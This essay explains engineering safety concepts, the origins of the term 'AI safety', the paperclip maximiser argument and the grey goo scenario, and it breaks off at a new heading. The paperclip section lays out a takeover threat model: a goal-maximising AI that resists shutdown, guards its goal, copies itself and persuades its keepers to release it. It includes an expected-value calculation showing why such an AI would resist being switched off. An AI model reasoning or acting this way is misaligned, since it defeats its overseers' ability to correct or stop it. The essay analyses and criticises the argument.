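# What "safety" means in AI: from paperclip maximisers and grey goo to the problems of current systems

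## What does "safety" mean in engineering and in AI?

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. It covers quite different kinds of work. Some people study how machines far more capable than any human could cause human extinction. Others look for faults in systems that companies already sell, or for ways a chatbot can hurt the person using it. Two imagined disasters come up often in the more speculative work. The paperclip maximiser is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Grey goo is a mass of self-copying microscopic machines that consumes the living world. The word "safety" is much older than AI, and engineers have a fairly settled meaning for it.

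### Risk and acceptability

In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses this definition as its baseline. Safety science, the study of accidents and their prevention, has other definitions, but this one dominates in industry. Companies that follow standards built on it can often cite their compliance as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

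Engineers can seldom remove a risk altogether, so someone has to decide how much risk is "unacceptable". Measurements can inform that decision but can't settle it. Tests might show that a machine will injure one operator in ten thousand years of running, but not whether one is too many. Fearnley and Habli therefore treat acceptability as a value judgement that varies between industries. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, finds the same idea in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard under which society's current values determine what counts as tolerable.

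The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, turned these ideas into a procedure in its standard IEC 61508. The standard covers electrical and computer-based systems that people rely on to reduce a risk, such as railway signals, crane load indicators, anti-lock brakes and electronic flight controls in aircraft. A basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) gives a simpler example, a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the motor and applies a brake.

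The engineers begin with a hazard analysis to establish what the protection must do. They might conclude that the brake must come on before the cover has risen more than 5 millimetres, and that the blade must stop within one second. They then assess the risk to establish how reliable the protection must be. That depends on the injury, which could be a bruise or an amputated hand, and on how often a worker lifts the cover, which could be many times a day or less than once a month. They express the required reliability as a "safety integrity level" from 1 to 4, which is level 2 in this example.

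In a later overview, IEC (2022) attaches numbers to the levels. A level 1 protection makes the harmful event between 10 and 100 times rarer, a level 2 protection between 100 and 1,000 times, and so on up to 100,000 times at level 4. Suppose a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A level 1 protection that makes this 80 times rarer reduces it to about one death every 800 years, without making the harm any less severe. Whether that is rare enough is again a question of values, and IEC's definition of tolerable risk refers to the "current values of society".

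IEC assesses the interlock switch, wiring, motor and brake together in a particular workplace, so none of these figures describes the brake alone. It holds that safety can't be judged without considering the whole system and its surroundings. Singhal credits the engineer Nancy Leveson with the general principle that safety emerges from a system as a whole and is not a property of any single component. The same machine would need a new assessment in a school workshop with untrained people near the cover.

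A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt someone. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 44 per cent of them, the primary cause lay in the specification, the statement of what the system had to do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), a paper on how to apply safety engineering to AI, criticises developers for equating safety with a system's meeting its intent. It separates system requirements from safety requirements. For the blade machine, the system requirement is that the blade cuts cleanly, and the safety requirement is that it stops within a second of the cover lifting. A machine with a broken brake can meet the first requirement while failing the second.

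### The vocabulary of AI risk

AI researchers have taken over the engineers' terms and added several. An accident is harm that the designers of a system did not intend. Misuse is harm that a person does intend, as when a fraudster has a language model write scam messages. (Guide 51 contains the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in a milder sense, the predictable behaviour of ordinary users, such as a worker who defeats the interlock to save time.)

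In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose dividing the whole field by intent, using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, reveals accidental corruption. It doesn't protect against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a secret key as well. The IEC made a similar distinction when it left precautions against unauthorised persons out of IEC 61508.

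Common usage is looser, and people still disagree about which harms "safety" should cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, treats malicious use as a safety issue, along with malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition covered.

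Some terms describe the scale of harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, and legislators who use the term set a threshold in deaths or financial damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction. An agent booking a journey, for example, would search, compare prices and pay without checking with the user at each step. Developers train many such systems partly by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger compares this training to teaching a dog tricks with treats. The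 trainer controls the treats but has to infer what the dog has learned.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Such gaps arise easily when a system is trained to maximise a score, because the score is only a proxy for what the developers intended.

### How "AI safety" got its name

The worry predates the phrase "AI safety". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described it in the journal *Science* in 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Checkers programs had already refuted that belief, because they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

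Wiener's main point was that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. An off switch does not help if they do not know when to press it. The article's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory breaks down, and an engineer would recognise the problem as a faulty specification. Wiener warned that before starting such a machine, people should make sure that the "purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

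*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) starts a separate lineage with Wiener, one that leads to existential risk and stands apart from conventional safety science. Wiener's bottle factory example suggests that the two began closer together. But Wiener also warned, in the passage Wang quotes, that capable machines might come to dominate people.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) presents Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom as the two central figures in the theoretical work of the 2000s. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI, and it later turned to studying the dangers of one. He preferred the term "Friendly AI" for a benevolent AI whose actions would, on the whole, benefit humanity. Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005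 and wrote about superintelligence, meaning an intellect far ahead of the best human brains in practically every field. Both argued from a model of an AI system as a rational agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected value, and asked what such an agent would do if it had real power. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the results to a wide readership in 2014.

Around 2015 people in this circle adopted the phrase "AI safety". Krueger, a member of the community who was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), says they chose the broad term to gain respectability, because it put the fear of extinction in the same category as ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that proposed a research agenda on accidents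 in machine learning. Krueger was well placed to hear the community's reasons, but offers this explanation as a personal view and cites no document from the time that gives respectability as the motive.

Other histories explain the same years without relying on the choice of word. Burden and colleagues, who do not mention it, attribute the field's growth after 2014 to the publicity around Bostrom's book and to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which took off from 2012 and drew in researchers and money. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says the field took formal shape in the mid-2010s because organisations were starting to use AI systems in practice. If that is right, the meaning of "safety" may have broadened simply because there were now real accidents to prevent.

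Writers disagree about which meaning came first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes the 2016 paper as turning their philosophy into a technical programme, which matches Krueger's order of events. Fearnley and Habli treat the engineering sense as the original and existential risk as one of several later additions. The two sides are mostly tracing different things, since engineers had the concept decades earlier, but the people who made "AI safety" the name of a research community came to it largely from worries about superintelligence. Other writers therefore support Krueger's sequence, but the only evidence for the motive is Krueger's own account. That motive is also compatible with the more mundane explanation, because a respectable name would have attracted few machine-learning researchers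 without working systems to study.

A survey of those researchers hints that defining AI safety broadly can increase support for it. The questionnaire in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described AI safety as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following the operator's intentions, without mentioning extinction. Of those who answered, 68 per cent wanted the field to have a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. The paper warns that the two surveys defined the term differently, so part of the rise may come from the wording. That would fit Krueger's account of why a broad term was useful, but it is not evidence that anybody planned it.

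Some of the people who had adopted the term "AI safety" then found it too broad. According to Krueger, they began to say "existential safety" when they meant extinction, because "AI safety" no longer made that clear. "Alignment" had a similar origin. It referred to one hard technical problem, how to build an AI system whose goals match its user's so well that the user can delegate to it and trust it not to turn against them. Most AI researchers were not thinking about that problem at the time, and many doubted that it was real or found it silly to talk about a program's goals at all.

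GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, changed their minds. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a short list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue the pattern. The model could translate, but it had no tendency to do so on request. Developers took up alignment techniques to make models follow instructions, and "alignment" soon came to mean getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger describes a researcher who now claims to do alignment and none of the "crazy" safety work. Krueger thinks the same person might have claimed five years earlier to do safety and none of the "crazy" alignment work.

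*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* lists several reasons why an aligned system might still be dangerous. Developers may be unable to tell whether a system is aligned, which Krueger calls the assurance problem and suspects may be harder than alignment itself. They may also align the system with the wrong party, such as a company that cares about profit and not about people. Krueger fears extinction, while *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* comes out of safety engineering, but both argue that showing a system does what its makers intend is not enough to show that it is safe.

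"Security" is the most recent of the replacement names. Krueger attributes some of the rebranding to politics, because the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry had come to treat "safety" as a left-wing cause. But "security" already has a technical meaning in computing. As Singhal describes it, a system's owner writes a policy that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. Security is therefore judged against the owner's policy, while safety is judged against the risk that society will tolerate. A blade machine behind a door that only trained staff can open is secure, but whether it is safe still depends on the brake.

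## What does the paperclip maximiser argument say?

Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, eleven years before *Superintelligence*, in a short paper called *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper mentions paperclips in only two sentences. One is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, and illustrates that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Such a mind might serve humanity with no wish to rebel, or its only goal might be to make paperclips, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. The other sentence is in a discussion of what could go wrong. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the machine turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

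Bostrom had little space and called the whole paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas, so the caveat also applies to Bostrom's hopes for superintelligence. Bostrom expected it to help end disease and poverty, and to reduce other threats to human survival, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies, whereas a superintelligence built first might remove the danger from nanotechnology. Bostrom therefore concluded that the least risky course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

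According to LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of these ideas, paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because making paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, stirs no strong feelings.

### The four premises

The 2003 paper does not lay the argument out in steps. With later work by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro added, it has four premises:

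1. Almost any final goal can go with a high level of intelligence.
2. Resources and survival are useful for most final goals.
3. The machine's goal leaves out things that people value.
4. The machine is powerful enough to overcome human resistance.

If all four hold, the machine takes what people need to live and prevents them from stopping it. It does so without malice. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else.

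In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here refers to skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and does not imply wisdom. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, since a very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted in a footnote that giving a machine a particular goal may still be hard in practice.

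The premise about resources and survival owes most to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which uses the example of a robot built only to play good chess. The robot can't play when it is off, so it has a reason to keep people from turning it off. It also has a use for more computing power and, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds, for money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It might copy itself to other places so that losing one copy would matter less. It also has a reason to protect its own goal. In a 2008 talk on *The basic AI drives*, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist changes its goal to burning them. That would be a disaster by the standards of its original goal, so the agent should guard against such a change.

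Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which *Superintelligence* took up two years later. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival, better technology and more resources. Bostrom thought Omohundro's word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without feeling an urge to, because not filing would interfere with their other goals.

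The remaining premises make the shared instrumental goals dangerous. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible places no value on human life. It would also have reasons to kill people, because they might try to stop it and their bodies are raw material. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would be powerful because it would plan better than its opponents and invent technologies they did not have. Even on an isolated computer with only a text screen, it might persuade its keepers to let it out.

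### Shutdown and recounting in numbers

In an invented example, a paperclip machine's operators are about to switch it off. If it lets them, the final total will be a million clips (10^6). If it resists, it has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and making a trillion (10^12), and a 99 per cent chance of ending up with none. The expected number of clips from resisting is 0.01 × 10^12 = 10^10, ten thousand times as many as from allowing the shutdown, so a machine that maximises the expected number of clips resists. It would do so at any chance of success above one in a million.

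The argument depends heavily on each extra clip counting as much as the one before. Suppose the designers had instead given the machine one point for every tenfold increase in the total, and nothing for ending up with no clips. A million clips would then score 6 and a trillion would score 12. With a 1% chance of success, resisting would have an expected score of 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, compared with 6 for accepting shutdown. Resisting would have the higher expected score only if its chance of success were above 50%. More clips would still score higher than fewer, but the machine would have much less to gain from a gamble.

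Capping the goal, for instance at exactly 1,000 clips, might not be enough of a precaution, as Bostrom found when he considered a machine with the goal of making 32. After finishing the thousandth clip, the machine can't be completely certain of its count. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, and a recount with better sensors would make it 99.99 per cent sure, the recount adds 0.0009 to the probability that it has met its goal. If the machine has no other goal, even this tiny gain makes recounting its best option. It can then recount again or inspect each clip for defects, and every check gives it some use for more resources.

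Bostrom added the condition that using the extra resources must not sacrifice anything the machine values. In the example, a penalty of 0.001 for each recount would end the process at once, since the recount gains only 0.0009. The designers would then have to make sure that the penalty covered everything the machine might use. A penalty for using electricity, for example, wouldn't discourage it from taking over somebody else's sensors.

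### Minsky's machine and the proof of November 2026

An older story follows the same pattern. Writers usually credit it to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, though editors at the LessWrong forum say only that it "possibly" comes from him. Somebody sets a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine needs more computing power, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, it converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

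The Riemann hypothesis story improves on the paperclip example by showing that the danger does not depend on a silly or endless goal. Mathematicians wanted a proof, and the task ends once one is found.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody yet has a version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

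*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account, which describes a joint effort. Alpöge chose which two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and Claude then "far outpaced" its partner. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic asked Claude to make in August 2026, is closer to Minsky's set-up because it failed. The machine in Minsky's story goes looking for more computers at that point, whereas Claude offered to write up a lesser result it had found on the way and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

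These events refute one reading of Minsky's story, that a hard enough problem will by itself push any machine able to solve it towards seizing the world's computers. They are much weaker evidence about the paperclip argument. Minsky's machine has one goal and the power to overcome resistance. Claude worked with a mathematician who steered it, on computers that turned out to be sufficient, and nothing suggests that it could have taken over the Earth's resources if it had tried. A single-minded prover with the same limited power might well have behaved the same way. Believers in the argument and sceptics would both have predicted that Claude would not try to seize resources that November, so the fact that it didn't does little to decide between them. Experiments that put resources or an off switch within a model's reach are more informative, and a later section covers them.

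Checking the proof resembles pursuing the capped paperclip goal. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the replay of all the proof's 175,187 modules through Lean's core checker, along with runs of independently written checkers. The communities then declared "full confidence" and stopped. Another checker would have added slightly more certainty, but mathematicians have other uses for their time and computers, whereas the machine with 1,000 paperclips has nothing else to do.

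Yudkowsky drew a more alarming lesson, which bears on the premise about power. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything a computer can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035, and as recently as July had expected it in the 2040s, although Mowshowitz points out that many of them seldom update their forecasts. The proof is good evidence that machine capabilities can arrive well before experts expect them. It is weaker evidence that a machine could defeat people who are trying to stop it, a task for which no developer has anything like a proof checker.

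### Objections and replies

Omohundro expected audiences to accept the argument about survival and start designing safer systems. Instead, according to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some people stood up "red in the face" to object, although a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. The logic is simple, and most of the serious objections concern whether it applies to real machines.

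One old objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and act on it, so no superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips. Bostrom's first reply draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a machine could believe that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he added that even if moral beliefs can motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty grasps moral truth. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. These replies seem to meet the objection, which has to show that such a machine is impossible, not just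 unlikely.

How likely a paperclip maximiser is depends on how people build AI. In 2012 Bostrom thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to make than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal down. But developers of current language models begin by training them on enormous quantities of human writing, and nobody enters a single explicit goal at any stage. The aims such a model ends up with are hardly a random selection from all possible aims. Bostrom's 2003 argument that a machine would protect its goal applied only to a machine with "a clearly identified top goal", which he remarked that humans may not have. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) stresses a similar limit in his later book, where he supposes only that a superintelligence *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals.

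Yudkowsky replies that nobody has to write the goal down. Many readers thought somebody had told the maximiser to make paperclips. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the lesson to be about a goal that arises inside the machine. People try to give it one goal, but its internal processes produce another that looks completely arbitrary to them. This answers the objection about explicit goals, but it doesn't show that an accidental goal would be the machine's only one or that it would have no limit. A model trained on human text could just as easily end up with a muddle of partly human aims, which could be dangerous in other ways.

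Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would come to behave as a maximiser, because it would look for exploitable inconsistencies in its preferences and remove them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel and never ending up better off. By a more general theorem in economics, an agent that others cannot exploit through such inconsistencies must act as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

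Bostrom accepted only part of this. Removing every inconsistency takes effort, and an agent loses little by keeping a few if it never meets a bookmaker who can exploit them, so real agents need not be maximisers. The theorem also allows many utility functions, so an agent that does maximise need not maximise anything like a count of paperclips. The machine that scored a point for each tenfold increase in paperclips was a perfectly consistent maximiser, and it accepted shutdown. A function that gave great weight to obeying the operators would be consistent too.

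Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to mean that for goal-seeking systems of the kind that already exist, the end always justifies the means. Omohundro's definition was milder: a drive is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers are therefore free to counteract it, and the disagreement is about how hard that would be. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro doubted that simple barriers would work, because a capable machine would treat them as problems to solve.

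A clever machine would probably understand what its makers meant, which is the objection newcomers raise most readily. But a machine that knows its makers wanted a modest supply of paperclips still has no reason to stop there if its goal is to make as many as possible. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that has to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness. It could rearrange people's faces, or cover the galaxy with tiny smiling ones, while knowing that nobody intended this.

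The objection does point to a remedy that Bostrom had already suggested in 2003. People could use the machine to work out the "real intention" behind a request, so they would not have to define everything they value. That works if the machine's goal is to do what they intend. Current language models are good at guessing what a user means, so the old worry that machines would take requests too literally is much weaker. It is harder to make the machine act on that understanding when another action would score higher.

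Much of the argument depends on the premise about power, which is the least philosophical of the four. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days, which would leave no time to notice and correct a bad goal. If progress is slower, developers can find faults in weaker machines first, and any one machine will have rivals. Rivals also weaken the case for endless expansion. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that faces competitors of similar strength or lacks efficient technology for doing so, and that nobody fully understood how such competition would change an agent's reasons. The technology Bostrom had in mind in 2003 was molecular manufacturing, which means building objects molecule by molecule. Bostrom's source was Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which also introduced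 the idea of grey goo.

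## What was grey goo, and what became of the warning?

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build things by placing atoms one or a few at a time. With the right instructions, an assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler worried about a version that could feed itself outdoors. Tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind might spread like pollen, out-compete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler said the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life could still be duller than a weed.

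Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which is dangerous because it plans better than people do, grey goo needs no intelligence, only the ability to copy itself and enough raw material.

### Thirty-six doublings

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's calculation of how long a self-copying machine would take to copy itself. He added up the atoms in its parts: several arms of about a million atoms each, a reader for the instruction tape, chemical processors, and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

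Ten hours is long enough for 36 rounds of copying. Each copy also makes copies, so the number of machines doubles every round and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion. They would still be easy to overlook. If their atoms are mostly carbon, they weigh about 1.4 milligrams in total, as much as a grain of coarse sand. Another 30 rounds, which take a little over eight hours, multiply that weight by a billion, to more than a tonne.

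The arithmetic is correct, but it predicts very little. Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of chemicals that somebody has supplied, and its copying speed is not unusual. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) points out that the fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so they could in principle produce the same 69 billion copies in about the same time. They haven't consumed the world because each kind can digest only certain foods and needs the right temperature and acidity.

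The grey goo argument therefore also needs the claim that engineers could build something that eats almost anything and outcompetes living things. According to Physics World's *the future of nanotechnology*, people found this plausible because cells rely on the random jostling of molecules to move their materials around, whereas engineers could use better materials than biology has.

### Food, wind and waste heat

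Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted to know how fast grey goo could spread. He called the process "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem. He first imagined a machine even smaller than Drexler's, about 70 million atoms, that could copy itself in 100 seconds and always had food within reach. It and its copies would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. Freitas then worked out what would slow the spread.

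Ordinary rock contains too little energy to run such machines, so they would consume living matter, which supplies both carbon and fuel. The designs proposed at the time also needed far more sulphur than living matter contains. This shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower.

The machines would also have to travel, and would need three or four weeks to drift on the wind from a single spot to the far side of the Earth. If released at a million evenly spaced sites, they would cover the ground in between in only about 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow an accident in one laboratory, but not a well-equipped attacker.

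Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would give off 100 megajoules. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so converting it would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. Freitas chose 4°C as about the amount of warming that climatologists would notice immediately. If the Earth became that much warmer, it would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun, and the heat would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly 20 months, to escape. Faster goo would heat the planet more. If the last doubling took less than about 12 days, the average surface temperature would pass the boiling point of water.

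The 20-month estimate depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler had suggested that a thousandth of that energy might be enough in theory, in which case the goo's last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that came close to using so little. Goo could also avoid detection by working slowly, but it would still have to consume living matter faster than it regrew. Freitas estimated that this would require consuming between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter a year.

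One variant in the study leaves much less time. Airborne goo that lived on sunlight and carbon dioxide would take almost two days to grow to 1 per cent of the amount needed to cover the sky, but only another three and a half hours to reach full cover, ignoring the time it would need to spread. Freitas's remedy was to launch defensive machines, which nobody knew how to build either, from a million sites, about one for every town. The machines would trail fine nets.

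Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every case he had examined, and that grey goo was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". But the defences would have to be in place beforehand. He recommended satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, a long research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves.

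### Bill Joy, Prince Charles and the Royal Society

Freitas was responding partly to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy (2000) that had just appeared in *Wired* magazine. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangers because they can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy expected that small groups would be able to use the new technologies with knowledge alone.

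Joy proposed that people "relinquish" the most dangerous technologies. Hughes writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to the subject, and that one of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Later in 2000, Joy criticised Freitas's defences, saying that a shield against goo would itself be dangerous. Freitas and Merkle replied that attempts to stop the research would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on protection.

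In Britain the story reached the newspapers in 2003, after Prince Charles began asking questions about nanotechnology. Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* suggests that so few people knew about the subject that Drexler's book, by then 17 years old, became the main source of information. In July 2004 Charles himself compared nanotechnology to an unsafe product on ordinary sale, rather than to anything that could copy itself. *When small is not always beautiful* reports his warning that without proper supervision nanotechnology could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide, the morning-sickness pill that caused birth defects.

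Scientists disagreed about whether grey goo was possible. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, wrote that it would break no known physical law. Many participants at a workshop for the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's joint study thought that self-copying "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). Bacteria show that something of that size can copy itself, so the participants' doubts make more sense if applied to Drexler's hard, factory-like machinery.

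The two academies published their report in July 2004, and its main concern was nanoparticles, the tiny specks of material that companies were already starting to use. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) summarised it as "No grey goo apocalypse likely, but still...". The academies recommended ordinary product safety measures. They wanted the law to treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as new chemicals, so that they would need rigorous safety tests and labels, and they wanted restrictions on "free" nanoparticles until researchers knew more about them.

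### Why a factory needs no goo

A month before the academies reported, Drexler had published his own revision, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) reprints the abstract. Phoenix and Drexler kept the idea that had made assemblers attractive, that a production system able to make more production systems can grow very quickly and cheaply. Early proposals had followed biology and given every tiny machine the ability to copy itself, but Phoenix and Drexler argued that no single machine needs this ability.

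In their design, simple robot arms sit in fixed positions inside a factory that can't move around. The arms make tiny blocks, which other machines join into larger and larger parts. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. The factory can't forage, because it runs on purified raw materials that somebody has to deliver. It also wouldn't evolve, since the design doesn't need to let small changes build up from one generation to the next.

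Such factories could still multiply. In notes of a conversation with Phoenix, Open Philanthropy (2014) gives the example of a factory that copies itself in a day and could yield a billion factories in a month (2^30 is slightly over a billion). The growth is exponential, as in Drexler's bottle, but it stops when people stop delivering supplies.

To turn a nanofactory into grey goo, engineers would have to shrink it, make it mobile, and give each unit a computer, a harvesting system and a way to process whatever it harvested. This would be very difficult and would make the factory no better at producing things. Nobody would do it by accident while developing a working nanofactory, because the early machines would be tools that couldn't run by themselves.

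Phoenix and Drexler thought somebody could build grey goo "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted it prohibited. The incentive argument is convincing for manufacturers but weaker for somebody who wants to cause destruction. They answered that such a person would have easier options. In *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics press release on their paper, Phoenix says that the more serious danger is a factory turning out powerful non-replicating weapons "in unprecedented quantity", which could lead to an arms race or war. That is a danger of misuse, whereas Drexler's book had warned about "certain kinds of accidents".

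The myth described in the press release was only that molecular manufacturing *must* use dangerous self-replicating machines, though the headline sounded like a retraction. A week later, Drexler (2004) gave his own version in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. The paper's message was that systems without self-replication are simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the hard work of building a runaway replicator. He repeated that physical law does not forbid one, but called the scenario "an obsolete distraction".

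Drexler complained that goo had drawn attention away from the choice of research paths and from competition between states. Researchers in other fields had adopted the word "nanotechnology", and he thought some of them wrongly denied that molecular manufacturing was possible because they wanted to distance themselves from goo. He still believed it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the dangers, but he wished he had started with desktop factories and picked a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication".

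The Royal Society's report only partly supports this complaint. Its panel was able to concentrate on nanoparticles despite the headlines. But Drexler wanted people to discuss a different technology, which by his account was largely unrelated to what the panel was studying and only shared its name.

### Mirror-image bacteria

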